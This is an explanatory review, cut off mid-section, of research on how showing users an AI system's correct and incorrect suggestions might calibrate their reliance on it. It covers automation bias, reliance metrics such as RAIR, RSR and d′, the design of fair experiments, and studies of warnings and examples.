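# Calibrating user trust in AI recommendations by showing correct and incorrect suggestions

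## Why people misjudge AI advice, and what showing them its errors is meant to do

In AI-advised decision making, an AI system suggests an answer and a person decides whether to accept it, as when a doctor uses diagnostic software or someone asks a chatbot how to plan a trip. The person and the system are often wrong about different cases, so a person who knew which suggestions to accept could do better than either would alone. But people often follow wrong suggestions and reject right ones. One proposed remedy, exposure, is to show users selected examples of the system's right and wrong suggestions, before or during their work, so that they learn when to rely on it.

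Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give a medical case. A doctor must decide whether to place a patient in a special outpatient programme, which is costly. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, predicts whether the patient is likely to return to hospital and recommends for or against. The doctor may know something that the electronic record lacks, such as whether the patient actually takes the medicine. The software may have more recent test results. Whatever the doctor does, there are four possible outcomes:

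| | The suggestion is right | The suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The person rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance also refers to the share of wrong suggestions that a user follows, and under-reliance to the share of correct suggestions that a user rejects.

Financial Express, in *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident*, described three hikers in California who planned a climb of Mount Shasta with Google's chatbot Gemini. According to the county sheriff, Gemini advised them to bring much less food and water than the trail required. They had planned an eight-hour ascent, but the trip lasted multiple days, and they spent a night in a canyon before rescuers reached them. If the sheriff is right about the advice, this was over-reliance, though it is unclear how much of the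 trouble came from the hikers' own choices.

Over-reliance often reflects automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. This can happen even when the user can see that evidence. *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read heart traces in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

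Trust is an attitude, a user's belief about how far they can depend on the system, while reliance is behaviour. The two usually change together, but not always. In experiments on financial planning at City St George's, University of London, more than 1,250 people made investment decisions, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could then revise their choices with real money at stake. Most disliked AI and preferred a human adviser, but the Ukrainian outlet Ракурс reported in *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей* that the AI's advice influenced their decisions just as much.

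### From misuse and disuse to appropriate reliance

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on simpler machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how operators deal with automation and described two opposite faults. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that the operator stops monitoring it properly or lets it bias a decision. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They traced much disuse to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is, and when a danger is very rare, even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms. Operators who see many of these errors learn to ignore the alarm, and so they will miss the real emergency too.

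*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) examines the part trust plays when people rely on automation too much or too little. In one of its cases, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. More trust would have helped the mills but not the ship, so Lee and See advised designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

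They also identified three qualities that make trust appropriate. Calibration is how closely a person's trust in the automation matches what it can do. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor if a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether a person's trust varies by function or moment, or applies only to the system as a whole. A navigator with highly specific trust might rely on the autopilot in open water and watch it closely near a coast.

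### Why an accuracy figure is not enough

Telling users how often an AI system is right doesn't show them which suggestions to reject, and can leave them with fewer right answers than if they followed every suggestion. Suppose the system answers yes-or-no questions and gets 80 out of 100 right. A user who follows every suggestion also gets 80 right. Another user tries to match the system's accuracy by following 80 suggestions and rejecting 20 at random. On average, that user rejects 16 right suggestions and 4 wrong ones, and ends up with 68 right answers.

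The second user lacks discrimination, the ability to tell the system's right suggestions from its wrong ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and argue that trust scores are a poor substitute for such measures. Someone can trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or score well by going along with a very accurate system without exercising any judgement.

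Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for people who build AI products, uses the example of an app that identifies plants from photographs. If three quarters of the app's training examples come from North America and the rest from South America, a hiker in Peru has reason to be extra cautious, but couldn't learn this from a single accuracy figure for the whole app.

### The user's picture of where the AI fails

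Users need some idea of where an AI makes mistakes to tell its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. Bansal and colleagues call the division between the cases an AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong its error boundary. A user's mental model is their own picture of that division, based only on the features they can see. The two may differ because the user and the AI see different information, or because the user has seen few cases and forgets some of them.

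To study how people form mental models of an AI, Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game set on an assembly line. An AI named Marvin recommended whether each passing object was defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a button that computed the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right recommendation paid 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a worker who accepts every recommendation earns nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. A worker who knows when Marvin is wrong, and accepts only the right recommendations, earns an average of 3.2 cents a round.

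The workers learned over successive rounds, and their earnings moved closer to those of a perfect player. One worker had to discover that Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. The worker later learned to override those too, then slipped on another red one, and only after that distrusted Marvin on all small circles, whatever their colour. Most of the worker's wrong decisions came before round 45. While learning, the worker had what Bansal and colleagues call an over-fitted model, which missed cases where Marvin fails. A worker who had started to doubt Marvin on every small shape would have had an over-generalised model.

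Workers also scored higher when one simple rule covered Marvin's errors than when two were needed, and scores generally fell as objects gained more visible features. The study's design favored high scores. Workers got a result after every choice, which few people get at work, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove spam.

Showing users well-chosen examples may produce this kind of learning deliberately. A user who sees suggestions along with whether each was right can notice what the wrong ones have in common. When a similar case comes up later, the user would then check or overrule the suggestion, but still follow the system on other cases. If this works, over-reliance falls and under-reliance does not rise.

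Research on older automation offers some support for showing users a system's errors. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results hurt trust more than a large but constant one, and that people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance. They also cite a study in which air traffic controllers trusted decision aids more appropriately after training on how the aids' reliability varied with the situation. Lee and See recommended that designers show past performance and how it depends on circumstances, which is close to the exposure researchers now test. However, a modern AI system can go wrong in far more ways than an industrial controller.

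### Two ways exposure can fail

Users may not learn an AI's weaknesses from practising with it. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) describes an experiment in which people used an AI assistant to help them judge from videos whether blood vessels were flowing or stalled. The researchers tuned two versions of the assistant so that each erred more on one kind of vessel. After working with the assistant, 72% of users disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of errors it made. Of the 33 users listed for the two tuned versions, only 9 correctly named the kind of vessel on which the assistant erred more, and most thought the errors were evenly spread.

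People may misjudge AI advice partly because of what they assume beforehand. In the experiments reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants tended to overestimate AI agents relative to themselves. They expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against it. Showing people an AI's failure on one kind of case can help only if it overcomes that expectation.

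The opposite danger is that, after seeing errors, users start to doubt every suggestion, including the correct ones. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes. Lee and See found that trust tends to follow an automated system's worst behaviour, and that distrust can reinforce itself because people who stop using a system no longer see it succeed.

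Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people react when an AI tool's errors follow a clear pattern. They showed 577 people ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new tasks, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly by whether the errors fell on easy or hard diagrams.

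Bidding less for a worse tool is sensible and need not reflect general distrust. If anything, these participants lowered their bids too little. At that reward, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents a task, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25. The tool's apparent value fell by 20 cents but bids fell by only 6, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's sense. Some of the shortfall may reflect participants' doubt about their own skill, since they had to write the prompts themselves. Average bids also don't show whether people grew more cautious about the particular diagrams the tool had failed on, which is what exposure is meant to achieve.

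In studies that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. Those operators could easily tell which controller had failed, whereas someone using a single AI system for every case has to work out which kinds of cases it gets wrong.

### Why fluent chatbots make it harder

A chatbot will answer almost any question, so users see only a small part of what it can do and must guess the rest. They usually judge it as they would a person, assuming that if it fails at an easy task, it will probably fail at a hard one. AI systems break this rule often enough that researchers, including Anthis and colleagues, describe a "jagged frontier", where a system fails at tasks people find easy and succeeds at ones they find hard.

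Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly paired questions, people did not change their estimate. This is a problem for using examples to calibrate trust in general-purpose systems, because an example from one subject may teach users nothing about another.

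When people do generalise, they can misjudge a better model more badly. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who sees it succeed may use it for all their mathematics, and get a higher share of wrong answers than from a weaker model that they rightly use only for arithmetic. They then used the survey data to predict which questions people would give to real models. Where mistakes had serious consequences, the most capable models they tested, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would give them.

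Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that a chatbot's style also affects trust. The more conversational it was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was badly wrong (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats this link as plausible for doctors but identified no study that had tested it directly.

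There is less doubt that people follow wrong advice from chatbots. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and let them consult a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. In one experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted it followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them*. So under-reliance was about 7% and over-reliance about 80%. They followed correct advice only 13 percentage points more often than wrong advice. Using the chatbot also raised their confidence, even after errors. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback on each item changed overall performance, but the pattern remained.

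In experiments by Valerio Capraro and colleagues, access to an AI also made people much less willing to admit that they did not know. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, using questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* reports that people working alone answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with access to the AI. Because the researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, the drop doesn't measure the effect of chatbots in ordinary use. But in the first experiment, people working alone declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined only 6%. Users who no longer feel unsure have little reason to recall an example of the system failing.

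## How to measure whether users rely on the AI appropriately

When people follow fewer wrong suggestions after seeing examples, they may have learned where the AI fails, or they may have become less willing to follow its suggestions in general. To tell which, researchers need to know what each person would have answered alone, and to measure separately how often people follow right and wrong suggestions.

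### Answering before and after the suggestion

In the most common procedure, the user answers a question alone, sees the AI's suggestion, and then answers again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took this procedure from psychology research on how people use advice from other people. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer, and could then revise both. Half also saw which words had most influenced the AI.

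The user's first answer, given before they see the AI's suggestion, shows what the AI changed. If a doctor misses a cancer after a wrong suggestion, it matters whether the doctor would have found it alone. The first answer, the suggestion and the final answer can each be right or wrong, giving eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the user already agrees with the AI, because someone who answers "fake", sees the AI answer "fake" and keeps that answer could be relying on either the AI or their own judgement.

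Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's suggestion has drawbacks. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out that many people at work see the suggestion straight away, and that a person who has committed to an answer may cling to it. They also reanalysed an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues and found that people who answered first followed the AI less often, and got fewer answers right, than people who saw its suggestion at once. Asking for a first answer can therefore change reliance, so a study should ask every group for one or ask none of them.

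In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) also told participants the correct answer after each final answer and asked them to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The ratings show how trust changes from one case to the next. The method would not suit a test of earlier training, though, because participants keep learning from the feedback.

### Rates on the cases of disagreement

Once researchers have both answers, they can calculate several rates from the cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's. Srinivasan and Thomason use these three:

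- Switch rate = switches to the AI's answer ÷ all disagreements
- Over-reliance = switches to a wrong suggestion ÷ disagreements in which the AI is wrong
- Under-reliance = right suggestions rejected ÷ disagreements in which the AI is right

Schemmer and colleagues use a pair of rates that measure success:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to a right suggestion ÷ cases in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right
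- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept ÷ cases in which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong

If a question has only two possible answers and the user and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. RAIR is then 100% minus under-reliance, and RSR is 100% minus over-reliance. With more possible answers, the user and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. RSR excludes those cases, but Srinivasan and Thomason's over-reliance rate includes them.

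Suppose a user disagrees with an AI on 40 two-option questions, and the AI is right on 30 of them. The table shows how the user might behave before training and after two kinds of training. The last row, d′, measures discrimination.

| | Before training | After training A | After training B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right suggestions (of 30) | 24 | 16 | 25 |
| Switches to wrong suggestions (of 10) | 7 | 4 | 3 |
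| Final answers right (of 40) | 27 | 22 | 32 |
| Switch rate | 77.5% | 50% | 70% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 47% | 17% |
| RAIR | 80% | 53% | 83% |
| RSR | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| d′ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Studies use different denominators, so their percentages may not be comparable. Before training, this user switched to the AI's suggestion in 7 of the 10 disagreements in which the AI was wrong, or 70%. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides the 7 by all 40 disagreements, which gives 17.5%. If the user had also agreed from the start with 10 other wrong suggestions, they would have ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 17 of the 20 cases in which the AI was wrong, or 85%. A study that shows the suggestion immediately can report only this last kind of figure.

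### Lower trust or better discrimination

Both kinds of training cut over-reliance by at least 30 percentage points, so both would seem successful if over-reliance were the only measure. But after training A, the user also rejects many more right suggestions and finishes with five fewer right answers than before, as one would expect if the training had only lowered the user's trust in general. After training B, the user rejects more of the wrong suggestions and slightly fewer of the right ones.

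Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise, can separate these two effects. Imagine that each suggestion strikes the user as more or less convincing, and that the user switches whenever it clears a certain bar. A user who becomes warier raises the bar for every suggestion. A user who gets better at discrimination finds right suggestions more convincing relative to wrong ones. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the average gap between the two, in standard deviations:

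d′ = z(RAIR) − z(over-reliance)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the center of the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the user follows right and wrong suggestions equally often. Before training, d′ is 0.84 − 0.52, or about 0.3. Training A leaves it at about 0.3, and training B raises it to about 1.5.

The height of the bar is minus the average of the two z values. It rises from −0.68 to 0.08 after training A, and to −0.22 after training B. After training B, the user is therefore also somewhat warier, but much better at choosing what to reject.

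d′ is imprecise when there are few wrong suggestions. If the user had switched to one more wrong suggestion after training B, d′ would have been 1.2. d′ also can't be calculated when a rate is 0% or 100%, so researchers usually adjust the counts slightly in those cases.

The same calculation gives a d′ of about 0.04 for participants in the hotel-review experiment who saw no highlighted words. They switched to right suggestions 30% of the time (a RAIR of 30%) and to wrong ones 28% of the time (an RSR of 72%). Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these participants were reluctant to switch whether the advice was right or wrong. Among those who saw the highlighted words, RAIR was 39% and RSR 69%, which gives a d′ of about 0.2, a small gain.

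In other experiments, some reliance scores rose without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations that only pointed to important features. But the explanations with examples also gave a lower RSR than no explanation, which suggests that people were more willing to follow the AI in general. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong suggestions without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the study found no evidence that explanations helped them make this distinction between right and wrong advice.

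An overall score can rise in this way because most AI systems in these studies are right more often than not. Schoeffer and colleagues give a formula for two-option questions. If the AI is right on a share *a* of the questions and a user with no discrimination follows a share *f* of its suggestions, the user can expect to get this share right:

(1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *f*

This gives a score of 68% for the earlier user who tried to match an 80%-accurate system. Following a random 90% of its suggestions would raise the score to 74%, even though the user would have learned nothing about the AI's errors.

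People can also reach equal accuracy through opposite behaviour. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right 70% of the time, and people who follow half of its suggestions at random get 50% of answers right. With one kind of explanation, they follow only 30% of suggestions, all of them correct. With another, they follow 90% and reject only correct ones. Both groups get 60% of answers right.

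### Calibration error

Researchers can also ask users how likely they think each suggestion is to be right, and compare the answers with how often the suggestions are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, the researcher groups the suggestions by the probability the user gave, finds the gap in each group between that probability and the share that was right, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a user gives 50 suggestions a 90% chance of being right and 40 of them are right, and gives another 50 a 60% chance and 35 are right. Both gaps are 10 points, so the calibration error is 10 points.

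A user can have a low calibration error without being able to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Someone who gives every suggestion from an 80%-accurate AI an 80% chance of being right has a calibration error of zero but doesn't know which suggestions to reject. Calibration error should therefore be reported with a measure of discrimination, such as d′ or the difference between the user's average estimates for right and wrong suggestions.

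More often, researchers calculate calibration error for the AI's own stated confidence. Srinivasan and Thomason simulated one assistant whose confidence matched its accuracy and another that was overconfident. Both stated confidence levels between 50% and 95%, but the first was right on 71% of questions and the second on 64%. A user who follows the overconfident assistant too often may simply believe its stated confidence, so a study that displays confidence should report how closely it matches the AI's accuracy.

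### What questionnaires and agreement rates miss

Many studies ask people whether they trust the AI. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without highlighted words and 4.40 with them, although RAIR differed by nine percentage points. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (0.425) between participants' trust questionnaire scores and how often they followed the AI's advice, which means the scores explained about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report lower trust, so a low score may come from a user who checks the AI's claims carefully.

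Trust ratings carry some information about reliance. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust seems to affect how readily users accept any suggestion, correct or not, which signal-detection theory calls the criterion. If ratings fall after training, that may show that users have become warier, but not whether they have become warier of the incorrect suggestions in particular.

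Agreement rates have the same weakness, and can make the worse training look better. Suppose the user in the table also agreed with the AI from the start on 60 other questions, and that both were right on 50 of those. The AI is then right on 80 of the 100 questions. The user gets 77 right before training, 72 after training A and 82 after training B. The user's final answers match the AI's 91% of the time before training, 80% after training A and 88% after training B. Judged by agreement, training A seems to have calibrated the user perfectly, because the user now agrees with the AI exactly as often as the AI is right.

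Companies that build AI products often have only such measures. *Measuring What Matters* (Nkoom, 2026) proposes a set for AI-assisted home search that includes how often buyers accept recommendations, how often they override them, and how they answer trust questionnaires. It treats a high acceptance rate as a warning of over-reliance if buyers rate the homes poorly after touring them, which adds some evidence of the recommendations' quality. Acceptance and override rates alone don't distinguish good recommendations from bad ones, so they would make training A look better than training B at reducing over-reliance.

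### Comparing users with a rational decision-maker

Before training, the user in the table got 27 of the 40 disputed questions right. Following the AI every time would have given 30. That suggests the user should rely on the AI more, yet 7 of the user's 13 mistakes came from following wrong suggestions, which is over-reliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) noticed this contradiction in published studies and proposed a way to resolve it.

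They compare the user with a rational decision-maker who, for each case, chooses between the user's first answer and the AI's. The comparison uses three scores:

- The rational baseline is the better of two fixed policies: always following the AI, or always keeping the first answer. In the example it is 30.
- The rational benchmark is the score of a decision-maker who makes the best possible choice in each case from the information available. If that information always revealed who was right, it would be 40.
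- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score possible for someone who switches as often as the user does.

What Guo and colleagues call reliance loss is the gap between the rational and mis-reliant benchmarks, and it comes from switching too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the user's actual score, and it comes from switching in the wrong cases. The table gives both losses for the example, assuming perfect information.

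| | Best score at the user's switch rate | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39 | 27 | 1 | 12 |
| After training A | 30 | 22 | 10 | 8 |
| After training B | 38 | 32 | 2 | 6 |

Before training, the user switches about as often as they should, and nearly all the loss comes from switching in the wrong cases. Training A adds a large reliance loss. It also reduces discrimination loss, although d′ hardly changes, because a user who switches on half the cases can lose less by choosing badly. Even switching at random would lose only 10 points at that rate, compared with 13.5 at the original rate. Discrimination loss is therefore best read alongside d′ when switch rates differ. Only training B takes the user above the baseline of 30, so only training B gives a reason to have a person check the AI's suggestions.

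Guo and colleagues express both losses as a share of the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, here 10 points. Because the losses are measured in payoff, a user who switches too often loses little if the two answers were about equally likely to be right. The method can also account for some errors being more serious than others.

Perfect information is rarely realistic because, as Schemmer and colleagues note, nobody can learn to spot errors that follow no pattern. If all an AI's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow it if it was more accurate than the user, and never follow it otherwise. The true benchmark in the example therefore lies between 30 and 40. Guo and colleagues estimate an upper limit by treating the outcome of every case as knowable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

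Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one by Lai and Tan, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it beat the human-AI team under almost every condition. Even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people improving on the AI. A later experiment by Bansal and colleagues used questions from the US law-school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but stayed well below the benchmark set by a rational decision-maker. They followed the AI too often, but most of the loss came from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations for such users should help them recognise when the AI will fail, rather than try to adjust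 their overall trust.

### What 22 studies found

Attempts to improve appropriate reliance have had mixed results. In their April 2026 review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis counted seven positive effects, five negative effects and six with no explicit effect. The attempts that helped include second opinions and measures that make people think before accepting a suggestion, while explanations based on examples or important features are among those with no explicit effect. Such explanations accompany a single suggestion and usually don't show users where the AI has been right and wrong, so we can't conclude from them whether doing so would help.

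The count is a rough guide. It weights small and large studies equally, and its categories overlap. Some entries in the negative group, such as harder tasks, are circumstances that made reliance worse rather than failed remedies. The studies also differed in what they measured. Thirteen reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance, and ten used RAIR. Training A would have looked like a success in a study that reported only over-reliance.

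The results also may not carry over to experts at work. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were novices, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Most of the studies looked at single interactions, so they provide little evidence about how reliance changes as people get to know a system.

### When there is no right answer to compare with

All of these measures assume that someone knows which suggestions were right. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers apply trust calibration to many decisions where no one does. They distinguish small-world problems, where people know the options and possible outcomes, from large-world problems, where people may not know all the options or even what they want.

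In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. By the measures above, this was appropriate reliance, because the suggestion was correct and the hiker followed it. But the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience, and the tool addressed none of those options.

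Benk and Sokol say that trust calibration also needs a fixed standard to judge the AI against, but an AI system can change what its users believe and want. They object similarly to Guo and colleagues' method, which requires known payoffs and so works only once someone has settled what the decision is about. They think AI tools should also help people work out their goals and options, and decide whether to delegate the choice to an AI.

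They admit that their alternative, judging a decision by how well the person framed it and chose a strategy, is hard to measure. Most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's decision a success on those grounds. They do not reject trust calibration for well-defined problems.

The objection limits where exposure can work, because showing users right and wrong suggestions requires knowing which are which. That is possible for a fake review, or for a diagnosis that a later test confirms. For a choice of home or career, it is possible only for parts of the advice, such as whether the AI stated the price or the entry requirements correctly. Even then, users may learn when to believe the AI's facts without learning whether it is answering the right question.

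### Designing a fair test

For tasks that do have right answers, a fair test of exposure has to show that people can use what they learned on new cases. The researchers would assign people at random to four groups:

- No examples of the AI's suggestions
- Right suggestions only
- Wrong suggestions only
- Both right and wrong suggestions

All four groups should study the same number of practice questions for the same time and see the correct answers. Otherwise, people who had merely improved at the task could seem to have learned about the AI. Everyone would then answer the same new questions, first alone and then with the AI's suggestion.

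Comparing the groups shows what people learned from the examples. If seeing only wrong suggestions makes people reject more of both right and wrong suggestions, over-reliance will fall, under-reliance will rise and d′ will stay about the same. Seeing only right suggestions could have the opposite effect. If people need to compare right and wrong suggestions to learn to tell them apart, the group that saw both should have the highest d′. Researchers need the group that saw only wrong suggestions to tell whether also showing right ones made any difference.

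The new questions should come from both inside and outside the AI's failure region, a describable kind of case on which it is often wrong. If an AI often misidentifies animals in photographs taken at night, the test needs new night-time and daytime photographs. The AI should be right about some of the night-time ones, to check whether participants now reject all its answers about photographs taken at night. During the test, the researchers should not tell participants which answers were right, because that would train them further.

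Researchers often include more wrong suggestions in a test than the AI would normally make. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of those participants saw. This gives more evidence about over-reliance, but the final scores no longer show whether users would do better in practice. When the AI is right in 75% of disagreements, the user in the example does better after training B than by always following the AI. If the AI were right in more than about 81% of disagreements and the user's rates stayed the same, always following it would be better. Researchers should therefore recalculate the scores using the AI's normal error rate.

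The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. Suppose researchers expect training to cut over-reliance from 50% to 35%, and want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If each person makes one relevant decision, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 167

people. A slightly different version of the formula gives 170, so four groups need about 680 people in all. The studies in Raees and Papangelis's review had 309 participants on average.

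A relevant decision is one in which the person initially disagrees with a wrong suggestion. If only half of participants disagree with a given wrong suggestion, the study needs twice as many people as it would if they all disagreed. Giving each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but by less than if the decisions were independent, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. With ten relevant decisions per person and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the formula gives about 48 people per group, compared with 17 if the decisions were independent.

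Showing that under-reliance has not risen can take even more people. With 170 people per group, one decision each and under-reliance of about 20% in both groups, the margin of error on the difference is about 8.5 percentage points. A study of that size could find no significant rise even if under-reliance had risen by several percentage points.

Users who have learned nothing can also score well by luck on very small tests. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a ten-question test where the AI is right seven times and a user follows seven of its suggestions, chosen at random. That user has an 18.3% chance of scoring higher than the AI.

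## Telling users about errors, showing them examples, or letting them experience failures

Before people start using an AI system, its makers or their employer can warn them that it makes mistakes, show them examples of its output, or let them practise with it until it fails. Practice can take hours, while a warning takes seconds, so practice has to improve people's decisions enough to justify the time. The best evidence that it does comes from small experiments on simulated control rooms, most over fifteen years old. Two studies of warnings and examples for newer AI systems found weak effects.

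### Telling users how accurate the system is

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested introductions to an email assistant that highlights meeting requests. They set its accuracy at 50% to make sure it fell short of the roughly 75% that their early trials suggested people would expect. In the first study, some participants saw a gauge showing 50%, and then all participants estimated the assistant's accuracy. The average estimate was about 68% among those who had seen the gauge and 79% among those who had not, so showing the true figure closed only about two fifths of the gap between estimated and actual accuracy.

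In the second study, 325 people used the assistant to deal with 20 emails. It came in two versions, each correct on 10 of the 20. One version mostly missed real requests, while the other mostly raised false alarms by highlighting emails that contained no request.

| | Version that missed requests | Version that raised false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted emails that did contain a request | 5 of 7 | 5 of 13 |
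| Unhighlighted emails that did not contain one | 5 of 13 | 5 of 7 |
| True accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy as users judged it afterwards | 58% | 71% |

After working through all 20 emails, users of the false-alarm version still overestimated its accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that these users forgave its errors because a false highlight is easy to ignore. A missed request takes more effort, since the user has to read the email closely and enter the meeting by hand.

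The gauge was accurate for both versions, but it didn't show which kind of error to expect. In the version that missed requests, highlights were usually right, so the emails worth rereading were those without highlights. In the false-alarm version, emails without highlights were usually classified correctly, and the highlighted ones were worth rereading. A warning that named the common error would have directed users to the right emails, but the study did not test one.

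Some participants saw the gauge, a set of example sentences, or a slider for choosing between more and fewer highlights before they started on the emails. The researchers then measured acceptance by combining answers about whether people would use the assistant, recommend it and find it helpful. For the version that missed requests, acceptance averaged 5.23 out of 7 among people who had seen one of these introductions and 4.56 among people who had seen none. Acceptance of the false-alarm version did not differ significantly. The introductions also did not significantly change how accurately or quickly people handled the emails.

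### Showing examples before use

The example sentences in that study ranged from an obvious meeting request to a sentence that probably wasn't one, each labelled with the assistant's classification. The assistant did not classify "Can we discuss in the morning?" as a request, though most people would. In the first study, people who saw the examples rated their own understanding of the assistant at 5.90 out of 7, compared with 5.44 for people who did not. Kocielnik and colleagues did not ask them to predict its errors, so they may only have felt that they understood it. Of the three introductions, the examples also showed the least sign of an effect on acceptance. But participants looked at the introductions for an average of 15 seconds, which is probably too little time to learn much about an AI's failures.

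A larger study of examples is more recent. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared introductions to an AI system that judges from a photograph whether a mark on the skin is melanoma, a dangerous cancer. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) Their 418 participants came from a UK sample stratified by sex, age and region. All of them learned the usual signs of melanoma, how to read the system's display, and roughly how accurate it was overall. They then received one of five introductions:

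- No examples
- Two "positive" examples
- Two "negative" examples
- One positive and one negative example
- One of each, plus a demonstration of the system's limitations

The demonstration showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin in it was the same. "Positive" examples were predictions the system made with high confidence and "negative" examples were those it made with low confidence, so the study did not compare correct suggestions with incorrect ones.

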